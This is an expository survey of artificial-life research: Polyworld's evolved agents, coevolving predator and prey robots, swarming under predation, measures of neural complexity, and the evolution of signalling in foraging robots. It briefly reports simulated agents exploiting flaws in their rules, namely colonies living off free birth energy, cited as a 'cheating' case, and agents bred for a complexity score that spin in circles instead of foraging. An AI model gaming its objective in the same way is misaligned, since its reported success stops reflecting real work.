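Edge running may have begun with poor steering, although it looks like a strategy for finding mates. Agents that steer badly end up against walls and in corners, and once enough of them are there, agents benefit from staying. Yaeger suggests treating this as a null hypothesis for real animals that gather along walls, so that a biologist would ask whether obstacles and poor steering could produce the same pattern before crediting the species with an elaborate strategy.

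### The indolent cannibals

For a time, nearly every run ended with agents that hardly moved. These "indolent cannibals" stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought and killed them, and ate their bodies. Yaeger recalls in *Polyworld Movies* that he began to worry.

The cause was a flaw in the energy rules. The program gave each newborn a good supply of energy, and none of it came from its parents. If a newborn started with 50 units and mating used 2 of its parents' units, a parent that killed and ate the child could gain up to 50 units, less the energy spent on the attack. A colony could feed itself this way without finding any of the food that grew in the world.

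Yaeger then made each parent give its child some of its own energy, in a share set by the parent's genes. If each parent gives 25 units, the child still starts with 50, but eating it now returns at most what the parents gave. After this change the colonies mostly disappeared. Yaeger reports that they still appeared near the corners of the world, sometimes for long periods. The later captions mention clusters and moving swarms, but not the old stationary populations.

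Colonies of the same kind still evolved when Yaeger removed the food that dead agents normally left behind, so farming the young for food could not have been their main advantage. Yaeger concluded that the main advantage was having mates always within reach, and therefore called the name "cannibal" something of a misnomer in the talk *PolyWorld*.

This seems to conflict with the importance of the free energy, but the two findings may both be explained if free energy at birth allowed a family to survive without eating. A newborn with 50 units that spends half a unit per step can live for 100 steps. If it mates in that time, the program gives its child another 50 units, and the family can continue this way as long as there is a partner nearby. Under those rules, an agent that left to look for food would risk losing its mates for something it didn't need. This explanation is a guess, because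 Yaeger does not state whether newborns still received free energy when the corpses left no food.

The test does not show why the agents killed each other. In runs where corpses provided no food, fighting used energy without providing a meal, so selection should have reduced it. Yaeger does not report how many killings occurred with and without food from corpses. Comparing those numbers would have shown whether the cannibals were aggressive because killing fed them or merely because nothing in their easy world penalised it.

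The case has since become an example of artificial agents exploiting a loophole. *How AI Agents Cheat* (2018) quotes a list of such cases, including a simulation in which giving birth used no energy and one species settled into a sedentary life of mating. "Cheating" is a loose description, because nobody had given these agents a task. They bred by whatever means the rules allowed. The mistake was in the rules, which made energy too easy to come by, but someone who watched the colonies without knowing about the energy budget might have blamed the cannibalism on hunger.

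### Waves of fighting among the dervishes

The best early evidence on aggression comes from a world where agents died if they fell off the edge. Its agents, called "dervishes", evolved to circle continually, which kept them away from the edge but still moved them around enough to find food and mates. The circling lasted for many hundreds of generations, while the amount of fighting kept changing.

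Yaeger could watch changes in aggression on the screen because fighting turns agents red. Long barriers divided the world into regions, with gaps at the ends where agents could cross. Most agents within a region were about equally aggressive. Then agents with a different level of aggression would arrive through a gap, and their behaviour would spread through the whole region in a wave of colour. Behaviours were most mixed at the boundaries. In *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger remembers the run lasting something like 1,000 generations.

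Yaeger compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither attacks than if both do. He thought the uniform behaviour within regions suggested tit for tat, the strategy of starting peacefully and then copying the other party's last move.

Dervishes had the senses needed for tit for tat, since they could see red on a neighbour and notice a fall in their own health. But the waves could also have arisen if each agent inherited a fixed level of aggression. If fighters enter a peaceful region, kill and eat some of the residents, and leave more offspring, the region turns red over several generations without any agent changing its behaviour. Once almost everyone fights, the losses may be so heavy that a neighbouring peaceful region produces more emigrants, and the red fades again.

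An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by moving a peaceful agent into a violent region. If the agent began to fight within its lifetime, it would be responding to its neighbours. If only its descendants fought, that would suggest selection. Yaeger doesn't report such a test. The spread of new behaviour from the gaps fits inherited aggression slightly better, though newcomers might also have provoked the residents. Yaeger also didn't measure the gains and losses from fighting, so it isn't certain that the agents faced a prisoner's dilemma.

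Even so, the dervishes show that aggression does not have to settle at one level when the world's rules stay the same. How well an agent does by fighting depends on how much its neighbours fight, which was also evolving. However, this was only one run, and when Yaeger wrote the captions years later, he still had not tried another world with deadly edges.

### Responses to sight and attack

Joggers, cannibals, edge runners and dervishes could all have lived as they did without vision. In other runs agents used their senses, and their behaviour was too varied for a single label. The earliest response to vision that Yaeger noticed was that agents sped up when something came into view, which could bring them to food or a mate sooner.

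Some agents also sped up when attacked, which took them away from the attacker. An early recording in *Polyworld Movies* shows an agent ignoring a neighbour that leaves it alone, then running from one that attacks. This suggests that the agent was reacting to the attack or to the attacker's colour, and not just to the presence of another agent. Other agents fought back. Fighting only when attacked uses less energy than fighting all the time, so selection could favour it even where attacks were common.

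Feeding became more efficient too. Some agents evolved to graze, slowing down whenever they reached food. Yaeger had expected this behaviour to evolve easily, but it never appeared in the early simulations and was still uncommon in later ones. In the latest run described in the 1994 paper, agents headed for food and circled it while they ate.

The same run produced agents that followed one another. Small swarms drifted across the world, and in one case a few agents seemed to be chasing each other. Swarming keeps mates close, as the cannibals' colonies did, and keeps bringing the group to fresh food, as the dervishes' circling did. According to Yaeger, a simple attraction to bright or moving objects would be enough to produce it, though nobody had analysed the networks to see whether they worked that way.

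Agents with the older networks, in which every neuron connected to every other, never sought food or followed one another in this way. Yaeger took this as a sign that evolving the wiring pattern made better nervous systems possible. This is plausible, but the two behaviours came from a single run, and the program had changed in other ways since the earlier runs.

### Limits of the evidence

Almost everything known about these behaviours comes from watching them. Polyworld's displays could show an agent's network as it ran or the population's genetic diversity, but Yaeger describes them as aids to intuition more than tools for measurement. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, a survey of the field, likewise calls the results qualitative and says only that distinct species appeared to coexist. Researchers began to measure the agents' networks only in the 2000s.

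Yaeger describes only populations that sustained themselves, and does not report how many others failed. In the successful runs, a single behaviour might occur in thousands of agents, and most of the named behaviours appeared in more than one run. But without the number of attempts, nobody can work out how likely a world is to produce fleeing or fighting back, or whether aggressive populations die out more often than peaceful ones.

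Yaeger changed the program throughout the period, so two populations might differ because of their worlds or because of the code. He kept copies of the old versions and made the latest one public, with the settings needed to repeat the more recent runs. The original program ran only on Silicon Graphics workstations. A modernised version, which the project page *Polyworld* dates to December 2004, ran on ordinary computers and kept about 90% of the original's functions.

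Agents in Polyworld could have used the lights on their bodies as signals, but Yaeger had neither found nor looked for such use, so the early work does not show whether they communicated. Agents could not carry food, so they could not hoard it outside their bodies or bring it to one another. Yaeger proposed letting them pick up and drop food, partly to give them a reason to cooperate beyond mating.

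Taylor sees a wider problem, because agents limited to the actions a programmer has provided cannot invent new ways of affecting one another. Yaeger accepted that a Polyworld agent could never evolve a sense of smell without a programmer's help, but pointed out that no living thing can evolve just anything either. Both points are reasonable, but the restriction matters much more to someone hoping that evolution will keep producing novelty than to someone asking when agents that can attack will do so.

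Polyworld could have been used to test whether its agents attacked relatives less than strangers. Yaeger (1997), in *Digital Digital Burgess Conference Follow-up*, proposed recording each attack along with the genetic difference between attacker and victim. If attacks became more common as that difference grew, he argued, one could reasonably claim to have found altruism. That result alone would not be enough, since sparing a relative is altruism only if the attack would have helped the attacker to reproduce. Because cannibals lived among their own families, the count would also have to allow for how often relatives meet, as Taylor-Davies and colleagues' measure of feeding did.

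## Predators and prey that evolve against each other, 1994–2019

Other researchers studied coevolution, in which populations evolve in response to each other, in a simpler setting than Polyworld, with one population of pursuers and one of evaders. Miller and Cliff (1994) argued that chases were especially worth simulating because they are common in nature, require animals to continuously adjust their movements to what they sense, and produce many evolutionary arms races, in which an improvement on one side favours an improvement on the other. Chases also often lead to "protean" behaviour, movement that helps an animal by being hard to predict.

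### Flat scores and cycles

When opponents evolve, an agent's score no longer measures how good it is. Suppose predators catch half the prey they chase. They improve until they could catch 70% of the original prey, but the prey improve too, so the predators still catch half. Their score is flat although both populations have improved. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

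Both populations can also keep changing without getting anywhere. Suppose predators have three ways to hunt and prey have three ways to escape, with these chances of a catch:

| Predator | Prey keep still | Prey run straight | Prey dodge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chases | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Heads prey off | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Waits | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If the prey keep still, selection favours predators that chase. Prey that run straight can outpace a chaser, so running straight spreads. Predators then evolve to head the runners off, prey evolve to dodge, and predators evolve to wait for dodging prey to run into them. A waiting predator rarely catches prey that keep still, so prey evolve to keep still again, and predators then evolve to chase. Each change raises the success of the side that makes it by 60 percentage points, yet after six changes both populations are back where they started.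 Every strategy in the table has the same average success, 50%, against the three strategies on the other side.

Experimenters can detect such a cycle by saving agents from each generation and testing later ones against earlier ones. In an arms race, later predators should do better against early prey than against current prey. In this cycle, the predators that wait appear long after the prey that keep still, but catch only 20% of those prey.

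Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller devised a test of this kind for their simulated pursuers and evaders, whose eyes and nervous systems evolved. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, and evaders evolved eyes that pointed sideways or backwards. Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, quote Cliff and Miller's conclusion that both sides became good at their tasks but were "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies". The published data did not show whether the two populations had evolved in a cycle.

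### Robots that hunt and escape

Nolfi and Floreano looked for cycles directly, using simulations of the Khepera, a small wheeled robot. The arena was 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey had no camera but could drive twice as fast, at up to 160 millimetres per second. Both had eight proximity sensors, which had a range of 3 to 4 centimetres and left gaps at the rear left and rear right. The networks were tiny, with 30 connections in the predator and 20 in the prey.

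In each of ten runs, a population of 100 predator robots and a population of 100 prey robots evolved for 100 generations. Every robot competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey scored 1. The best 20 robots in each population produced five offspring each. When Nolfi and Floreano repeated this experiment with real robots, performance and the course of evolution were much the same, though some of the simulated strategies did not appear.

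To measure progress, they tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents from all 100 generations, including later ones. Averaged over the ten runs, neither side improved. Predators switched between chasing the prey and waiting until it came within easy reach. Prey switched between keeping still near a wall and driving fast. Chasing worked against still prey, driving fast worked against chasing predators, waiting worked against fast prey, and keeping still worked against waiting predators. In the best run, prey discovered fast driving at generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98.

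A population can lose useful skills as it evolves. In a similar experiment with different settings, Floreano and Keller describe predators that became so quick at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls. They nearly always caught the prey before reaching a wall, so selection no longer removed predators that steered badly.

Nolfi and Floreano reduced the cycling in two separate ways. One was to draw each robot's ten opponents at random from all earlier generations, so that a strategy that worked only against recent opponents could not spread. The other was to keep recent opponents but give the prey a camera with a 240-degree view. The camera let prey keep refining the strategy they had. Without it, they could barely sense a predator, so they soon reached the limit of what they could improve and did better by switching strategy. Performance rose over the generations in both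 cases. When the prey had cameras, robots that had met only recent opponents tended to beat those that had met old ones, though results varied a lot between runs.

Nolfi and Floreano took the robots that did best against many opponents, stopped them evolving, and evolved new opponents against each one from scratch. In most set-ups, the new opponents soon won almost every time. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that cycling through strategies is not always a failure. If no strategy works against every opponent, a population can do no better than switch to whatever works against its current ones.

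In one set-up, with 13 obstacles and sensors that detected a lamp on the other robot, the best new predator caught the fixed prey less than 15% of the time in 8 of 10 runs. The earliest predators almost never caught it, so nearly all scored zero and selection had almost no differences to act on. The coevolved predators had started with easier prey, and in 9 of 10 runs the best of them caught the best prey at least 25% of the time. Coevolution can therefore produce abilities that selection against a single strong opponent cannot.

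### What kept progress going for 150,000 generations

Those runs were short, but in a longer experiment, more time alone did not produce lasting progress. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated robots for 150,000 generations, with 80 predators and 80 prey and five runs for each method. With an ordinary coevolution method, the robots never did significantly better against early opponents than against current ones.

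Their own method removes opportunists, robots that improve against their current opponents but get worse against others. Ten robots evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents chosen to differ from one another. The program then ranks the ten evolved robots and the original 80 by their results against all 80 opponents, and keeps the best 80. Suppose a mutant's success rises from 50% to 70% against its ten practice opponents but falls to 45% against the other 70. Its average across all 80 is 48.1%, so it ranks below a robot that stayed at 50%.

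With this method, both sides kept improving. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 out of 1 against prey from the same generation, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey from the last generation scored about 0.75 against predators from the same generation and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. The predators' score against prey from the same generation fell during the run, so anyone who looked only at that score would have thought the predators were getting worse.

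Tests against past opponents show only that robots can beat what their ancestors faced, so Simione and Nolfi also tested earlier robots against opponents from the final generation, which they had never met. Predators improved measurably on this second test until about generation 80,000 and prey until about generation 120,000. Their behaviour also became more complex until about generation 90,000, with more frequent changes of speed and direction.

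Simione and Nolfi attribute the progress to the removal of opportunists. The number of opponents can't explain it, because the ordinary method tested every robot against all 80. Slower turnover may also have helped. At most ten new robots could join a population after each 100 generations, so older kinds of opponent stayed longer. Choosing varied opponents and giving extra credit for beating strong ones helped too, since robots evolved with both features outperformed those evolved without them.

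Under survival-based selection, an agent that does well against its present neighbours leaves offspring, even if those neighbours' ancestors would have beaten it. Continual change in a simulated world is therefore poor evidence of improvement unless someone has saved earlier agents and tested later ones against them.

### Prey that swarm to confuse a predator

Coevolution can also change how prey behave toward one another. In *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012) tested the idea that animals swarm because a crowd makes it hard for a predator to single out a target. Their agents used Markov networks, which are sets of small logic gates that draw their outputs from evolved probabilities. These networks turn what an agent senses into movement and change by mutation and selection, as evolved neural networks do, though they aren't neural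 networks themselves.

Each trial put one predator and 50 prey in a closed square for 2,000 steps. The predator moved three times as fast as the prey and could attack once every 10 steps. Its chance of a catch was

*P* = 1/*n*,

where *n* is the number of prey it could see within 30 units of its target, counting the target. It always caught a lone prey, but caught one with four visible neighbours only 20% of the time. At every step, the prey's genome scored a point for each prey still alive, and the predator's scored a point for each one dead. Neither score mentioned grouping.

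After 1,200 generations, prey had evolved cohesive swarms in 70% of the 180 runs where crowds confused the predator, and in none of the comparison runs where they did not. An average of 34.7 of the 50 prey survived a trial with confusion, compared with 25.5 without it. Swarms drew more attacks, but more of those attacks failed. The prey responded only to one another, not to the predator, while predators evolved to attack prey at the edges of the swarm.

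Swarming did not evolve when the predator could see only the 60 degrees in front of it, because it then saw few of the target's neighbours. Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the coevolution of predator and prey morphology and behavior*, let the width of view evolve as well, in 30 runs of 25,000 generations. This produced another cycle, in which predators evolved a narrower view when prey swarmed, and the prey then spread out. A wider view makes scattered prey easier to find, so the predators' view widened again and swarming returned. Tests with fixed widths of view support this explanation, since predators with wider views caught more of the scattered prey.

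### Grouping out of self-interest

The 50 prey in a trial were identical copies, and their genome's score depended on how well the whole group survived. Olson and colleagues used copies so that no prey could gain an evolutionary advantage at the others' expense. These experiments therefore cannot show whether an individual would join a swarm for its own sake.

W. D. Hamilton, whose rule explains help between relatives, also proposed in 1971 that animals may group for purely selfish reasons. Suppose four prey sit around a pond with a 100-metre edge, at 0, 10, 50 and 75 metres. A predator comes out of the pond at a random point and takes the nearest one. The prey at 50 metres is the nearest animal along a 32.5-metre stretch of the edge, so its risk is 32.5%. If it moves to the 5-metre mark, between two others, its risk drops to 5%. The predator still takes one animal, so the combined risk of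 the other three rises from 67.5% to 95%. A herd can form this way even though each move into it raises the combined risk of the others.

In *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack* (Olson, Knoester and Adami, 2013), each prey had its own genome and was scored only on its own survival. With 250 prey and no attacks, the prey spread out. When simulated attacks repeatedly removed prey from the outside of the group, tight swarms evolved in under 1,000 generations. With attacks at random points, they took more than 5,000 generations to evolve. Swarming did not evolve when attacks from outside were combined with frequent attacks on the densest part of the group.

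When the predators evolved too, selfishness alone did not make prey swarm. Prey swarmed if crowding lowered a predator's chance of a catch, with an average density of 26.2 on the researchers' measure. Without that rule they scattered, and the density was 3.9. The rule also means that a prey animal joining a crowd can protect its neighbours as well as itself. Animals in a swarm may therefore be protecting each other or just hiding behind each other, and an observer has to measure what happens to the neighbours to tell which.

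It is also uncertain how much confusion matters compared with dilution, the lower chance that a predator picks any one member of a larger group. *A Balanced Mixture of Antagonistic Pressures Promotes the Evolution of Parallel Movement* (Demšar, Štrumbelj and Lebar Bajec, 2016) cites a study that found dilution more important. In the paper's own simulations, prey grouped when predators attacked the nearest or outermost prey, and dispersed when predators attacked the centre or the densest areas. Prey were most likely to move in parallel, like a school of fish, when the two kinds of attack were roughly balanced.

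### Aggression as an assigned role

None of these experiments shows when agents become aggressive, because the experimenters decided in advance which population would attack. Olson and colleagues' evolving predators attacked automatically whenever a prey they could see was close enough and enough time had passed since their last attempt. In the robot experiments, touching the prey counted as catching it. Predators scored only for catching prey, had nothing else to eat and faced no prey that could fight back. Kanagawa and Doya's 2025 simulation also began with separate predators and prey.

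Predators in the chases therefore evolved skill, such as choosing whether to chase or wait and which part of a group to approach. In Polyworld, by contrast, the amount of fighting could evolve, as it can in the larger open worlds of 2024–2026. To study aggression in coevolving predators, an experimenter would have to give them another source of food, make attacks use energy, and count how often they still attacked.

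## Testing whether selection shaped Polyworld's brains, 2005–2017

Observers could not tell by watching Polyworld's agents whether selection had changed their networks or the networks had merely drifted. In the mid-2000s Yaeger, by then at Indiana University, extended the modernised program to record the activity of every neuron in an agent from birth to death. Over the next decade he and several colleagues used these recordings to measure how the networks changed and compared them with networks that had evolved without selection.

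### A measure of complexity

Yaeger and Sporns, in *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology*, used a simplified form of a measure that Olaf Sporns had helped to devise for brains. A network scores highly if its neurons depend on one another but don't all do the same thing. The measure uses entropy, written *H*, which is the unpredictability of something in bits. A neuron that is on half the time, at random, has an entropy of 1 bit. If *X* is the whole set of neurons and *x*ᵢ is one of them, the complexity is

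*C*(*X*) = *H*(*X*) − Σᵢ *H*(*x*ᵢ | *X* − *x*ᵢ)

The first term is the entropy of the whole network. Each term in the sum is the uncertainty that remains about one neuron for someone who already knows what all the others are doing. The difference is the part of the network's entropy that comes from interactions between neurons. Three neurons, each on half the time, give these results:

| How the neurons behave | Entropy of the network | Sum of remaining uncertainties | Complexity |
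|---|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All three always match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two are independent, and the third is on only when they differ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Pure noise therefore scores zero, even if the network is very active. The researchers usually left out the input neurons and could calculate an agent's complexity only after it died. Williams (2019) explains in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior* that the published values are per neuron.

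In ten runs of 10,000 steps, Yaeger and Sporns found a modest but statistically significant rise in complexity. The networks kept about the same number of neurons but gained connections, and the gene values for learning rate rose steadily. Yaeger and Sporns tracked these values across the whole population, but measured the networks in only the ten highest-scoring agents to die in each 1,000 steps. They had no runs without selection for comparison. The first agents' networks were so simple that random change could do little but make them more complex. Maynard Smith had called this the "obvious and uninteresting explanation" for the growth of complexity in living things.

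### Replays without selection

Yaeger and colleagues tested that explanation with replays of normal runs. Each replay had the same founders as the normal run and the same timing of births and deaths, but the program chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. The agents' networks still controlled their behavior, but that behavior did not affect how long they lived or how many offspring they had.

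The normal run and its replay therefore have the same population at every step and the same number of births, so mutation has about the same number of chances to alter the genomes in each. The amount of mutation can still differ somewhat, because the mutation rate is itself a gene and can drift. But a difference between the normal run and its replay that recurs across many pairs should come from selection.

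Yaeger and colleagues ran ten pairs of simulations for 30,000 steps, or about 400 generations. They also removed two influences on the earlier results. In the first study, once the population reached its limit of 300, the program killed the agent with the lowest fitness score to make room for each new birth. In the new runs, the program instead made agents use more energy to stay alive as the population grew. Neurons and connections no longer used energy, so having a simpler network didn't save an agent any.

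The founders could not sustain their numbers without evolving. For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster with selection than in the replays. It then levelled off with selection but kept rising in the replays. From about step 8,000 to the end, complexity was significantly higher in the replays, averaging about 0.33 against 0.275 with selection.

The replays eventually levelled off too, but only because drift had randomized the genomes. In *How evolution guides complexity*, Yaeger (2009) puts this at about step 10,000, when roughly half the bits in the genomes were on. Further mutation then flipped individual bits without changing the averages.

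The comparison could be misleading because an agent's neural activity depends on what it sees. Agents that forage may see different things from agents that wander, which could change their measured complexity even if their wiring were the same. Short lives also left too little data for a reliable calculation. Williams avoided both problems by taking the networks out of the world and feeding each one 1,000 steps of random input. In ten new pairs of runs, complexity again rose faster with selection than without it during the first several thousand steps, so the early difference came from the networks themselves.

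### Good enough to survive

Yaeger and colleagues attribute the levelling off to evolution having found a "good enough" way to live. At first, agents with more complex networks survived and bred better. Once the population could feed and replace itself, most further changes to a network did harm. Selection removed these changes in the original runs but not in the replays.

Williams tested this explanation on the genes. They should vary more than in the replays if selection is pushing a population away from its founders, and less if it is preserving what works. Williams found that genes varied more with selection than in the replays for the first few thousand steps and less afterwards, as the explanation predicts.

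In three of the original ten runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, to about the level of the replays. Yaeger and colleagues think a more successful behaviour had appeared and spread, though they don't identify it.

In some other runs, complexity fell. Williams and Yaeger's *Evolution of Neural Dynamics in an Ecological Model* (2017) cites a proposal by the biologists Daniel McShea and Wim Hordijk that evolution may first produce more parts than an organism needs and then remove some to make it work better. This could explain the falls, but an average complexity score is not enough to tell whether the networks lost useless parts. Testing that would require removing parts from earlier networks and seeing whether the agents did worse.

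### Wiring, chaos and weak bodies

Other measurements showed the same pattern. In *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function*, Yaeger, Sporns and colleagues (2010) measured clustering, which is how often a neuron's neighbours also connect to one another, and path length, which is how far apart neurons are along the connections. Many biological nervous systems are small-world networks, meaning that they have high clustering and short paths. Clustering rose faster with selection until about step 11,000, and path length fell faster until about step 7,000. The replays then overtook the runs with selection on both measures.

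The evidence for small-world wiring is weaker than these results suggest. Even the replayed networks were more clustered than random ones with the same number of connections, probably because Polyworld's genes describe connections between groups of neurons. One version of a standard index of small-world wiring showed the expected pattern, but another reversed it, and the researchers chose not to publish only the favourable one. Their own index, which compared each normal run directly with its replay, gave consistent results.

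Williams and Yaeger asked how close the networks came to chaos, where a tiny disturbance grows until the network's activity is unpredictable. They copied each network, changed the copy's activity slightly, and tracked the gap between the two. They averaged ln(ε₁/ε₀) over 1,000 steps, where ε₀ is the gap before a step and ε₁ the gap after it, and reset the gap after each step. The average is −0.69 if the gap halves at every step, and zero if it stays the same, which is roughly where chaos begins. Networks near that point may be good at both storing and passing on information. For the first 6,000 steps of the simulation, selection moved the networks towards zero faster than drift did, but it then left them well short of it.

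In Williams's runs, selection made the gene for strength more uniform than any other, including the genes for wiring, and agents evolved to be weak. Their colours showed that they were inclined to mate but not to fight. Fighting brought little benefit because it used more energy than any other action, food was plentiful, and Williams had set dead agents to leave no food behind. But strength also multiplies the energy an agent uses for everything it does, so weak agents might have spread even if fighting had been worthwhile.

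### Spreading out over food

Complexity does not measure how well agents feed, so the group also studied where they went. In *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, first presented in 2006, Griffith and Yaeger (2011) compared Polyworld's agents with a prediction from ecology. In an ideal free distribution, the share of animals in each patch equals the share of food there. Suppose a rich patch supplies 80 units of food and a poor one 20, and 100 agents divide equally between them. Each agent in the rich patch gets 1.6 units and each in the poor patch gets 0.4, so agents in the poor patch gain by moving. Once 80 agents are in the rich patch and 20 in the poor one, every agent gets 1 unit and none would gain by moving.

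The world was a square 100 units on each side, with a band of food at each end and an empty region between them. Griffith and Yaeger varied the bands' sizes and their shares of the food, and ran each version for 10,000 steps.

Each run began with 90 copies of an agent whose genome the researchers had designed. The agent tended to move towards green, the colour of food, to turn away from red and attack it, and to try to mate with blue agents, so attraction to food did not have to evolve from nothing. The founders still could not sustain their population without evolving. Runs that started from random genomes gave essentially the same results, though the time they took varied greatly.

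In the run that Griffith and Yaeger illustrate, most of the food was at the distant end of the world and the agents began evenly spread. By the middle of the run, most of them had gathered in the distant patch and were eating its food faster than it grew back. The near patch, with few agents, held more than its intended share of food. By the end, the agents' distribution nearly matched the food supply. Other versions ended in much the same way:

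| Food in the richer band | Agents there, bands of equal size | Agents there, bands of equal density |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 70% | 73% |
| 80% | 76% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% |

These percentages exclude the agents outside both bands, about one in eight. The match also held only on average, as the numbers swung continually. When agents crowded into a band, its food ran down, some of them left or died, and the food recovered.

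The match depended on these shortages as much as on the agents' networks. When Griffith and Yaeger made the program replace food in the band where an agent had eaten it, the rich band stayed rich and nearly all the agents ended up there. So an agent might only need to head for the food it can see, without comparing the two bands or counting its rivals.

This study had no replays, and its program still used the fitness score to choose which agents to kill when the world was full. The ten pairs of complexity runs provide a better test, because they had unequal food patches and a designed founder, and did not use the score. Yaeger found that agents approached the ideal distribution by about step 4,000 with selection, but never did in the replays. The designed genome was therefore not enough to bring agents close to the ideal distribution without selection.

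### Complexity without useful behaviour

Complexity and foraging improved over the same period in runs with selection. Breeding agents for complexity might therefore be a short cut to intelligent behaviour, and Yaeger tried it. This version of Polyworld kept a list of the most complex agents so far, typically 30, and replaced each agent that died with the offspring of two agents from the list. Complexity was now the fitness function, and agents no longer had to find mates to have offspring.

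Average complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times its level in the other runs. After about 6,000 steps, most agents were spinning in small circles and ignoring food and one another. Yaeger suggests that spinning raised the score because it constantly changed an agent's view while keeping neighbouring pixels, and successive images, related. Later in the run the agents' behaviour became more varied, but they still didn't look for food.

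Yaeger published complexity scores for only one such run. In *Polyworld Movies* he describes another, with moving food and growing barriers, in which complexity again rose about threefold but the agents never paid much attention to the food. That world was hard, and ordinary selection had not done well in it either.

Breeding for complexity can produce useful behaviour in a setting simpler than Polyworld. Yaeger cites an experiment by Sporns and Max Lungarella in which a simulated robot arm selected for complexity grasped a moving block as efficiently as one selected for grasping. The block was the only orderly thing the arm could sense, so the arm could score highly for complexity only by attending to it. A Polyworld agent can get a complex stream of images from barriers, food and other agents without doing anything that helps it survive.

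A more complex network is not necessarily better adapted. Random replays produced more complex networks than selection did, and breeding for complexity produced the most complex networks, but neither produced agents that foraged well. Williams measured adaptation more directly, by counting how much food agents ate and how often they bred. For the replays, he counted the births that would have occurred if the program had allowed them. Both rates rose under selection but drifted slightly downwards in the replays.

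## Signals, deception and silence among evolved foragers, 2007–2023

An agent that finds food can help others forage by revealing where the food is, or hinder them by hiding it. Nobody had checked whether Polyworld's agents used their lights as signals. Starting in 2007, researchers tested when evolving agents begin to signal and whether their signals are honest.

### Cues before signals

Communication requires both signalling and responding, and neither trait is useful without the other. An agent that evolves to flash when it finds food gains nothing if no other agent responds, and it loses energy if flashing uses any. Nor does an agent benefit from evolving to approach flashes before others produce them. Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* that each trait alone is neutral or harmful, so it can easily disappear before the other evolves.

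The usual explanation for how signals begin is that agents first respond to a cue, which is information that an animal gives away by accident. *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) gives the example of an injured bird, whose awkward movements show predators that it is easy to catch. Once predators respond to these movements, healthy birds can evolve to fake an injury and draw predators away from their young. The cue has then become a signal, a behaviour that evolved because of its effect on others.

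Signals that evolve may not stay honest. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that deceivers will soon spread if they leave more offspring than honest signallers. Great tits, for example, give false alarm calls that scare other birds away from crowded food. Relatedness may discourage deception, since misleading a relative harms an animal that shares some of the deceiver's genes. An earlier simulation by Marco Mirolli and Domenico Parisi suggested that agents signal better about edible and poisonous objects when they often communicate with siblings, but Mitri notes that the study lacked a statistical analysis.

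### Robots with food and poison

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) tested the effect of relatedness on simulated robots. Ten robots at a time searched an arena 3 metres square with one food source and one poison source. Both sources gave off red light visible from anywhere in the arena. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper around them, which was grey at the food and black at the poison.

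Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue light. Its network had ten inputs: one for food, one for poison, and eight for the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of its view. Thirty connections led from these to three outputs, which controlled the two tracks and the blue light. The robots started with random connections, so at first blue light had no meaning.

A robot's fitness score determined whether it bred. In each one-minute trial, it gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost a point for every twentieth of a second at the poison. Switching on its light to signal did not directly affect its score, but attracting other robots to the food could lower it, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

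Floreano and colleagues varied how related the robots in a colony were and whether selection acted on individuals or colonies. Each colony consisted of either ten identical clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots or all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies. For each of the four combinations, 20 populations evolved for 500 generations, and further populations evolved with the robots' lights disabled.

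| Colony | Parents | Where robots signalled | Effect of having lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | best colonies | at the food or at the poison | better foraging |
| Clones | best individuals | at the food or, weakly, at the poison | better foraging |
| Strangers | best colonies | at the food or, weakly, at the poison | better foraging |
| Strangers | best individuals | away from the food | worse foraging |

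According to Mitri, having lights raised average foraging scores by 7.1% to 16.7% in the three successful combinations and lowered them by 4.7% in the fourth. Each figure compares populations with and without lights under the same method of selection, which matters because the four methods produced different foraging scores even when no robot could signal.

### Two honest codes

When colonies were made up of clones and selected as wholes, robots signalled mainly at the food in 12 populations and mainly at the poison in the other 8. To test how robots responded to the signals, Floreano and colleagues placed each robot 50 centimetres from a stationary robot with its blue light on and checked whether it moved closer. Robots approached the light in all 12 populations that signalled at food, and avoided it in 7 of the 8 that signalled at poison.

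Populations that marked food foraged better than those that marked poison, with average scores of 259.6 and 197.0. A robot at the food can keep its blue light on while it eats, and that light stays visible when the crowd hides the red light behind it. Even so, no population of clones selected by colony changed from one code to the other in the last 200 generations. To change from marking poison to marking food, robots must both light up at food and approach blue light, and either change alone does harm. A robot that lit up at food would drive away others that still avoided blue light, and a robot that approached blue light while others still marked poison would head for the poison.

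Populations that marked poison less consistently could switch to marking food. Among robots that marked poison, clones selected by colony lit up for 82.3% of their time near it, compared with 18.3% for clones selected individually and 24.0% for unrelated robots selected by colony. In the last 200 generations, three populations of individually selected clones and one population of unrelated robots switched to marking food.

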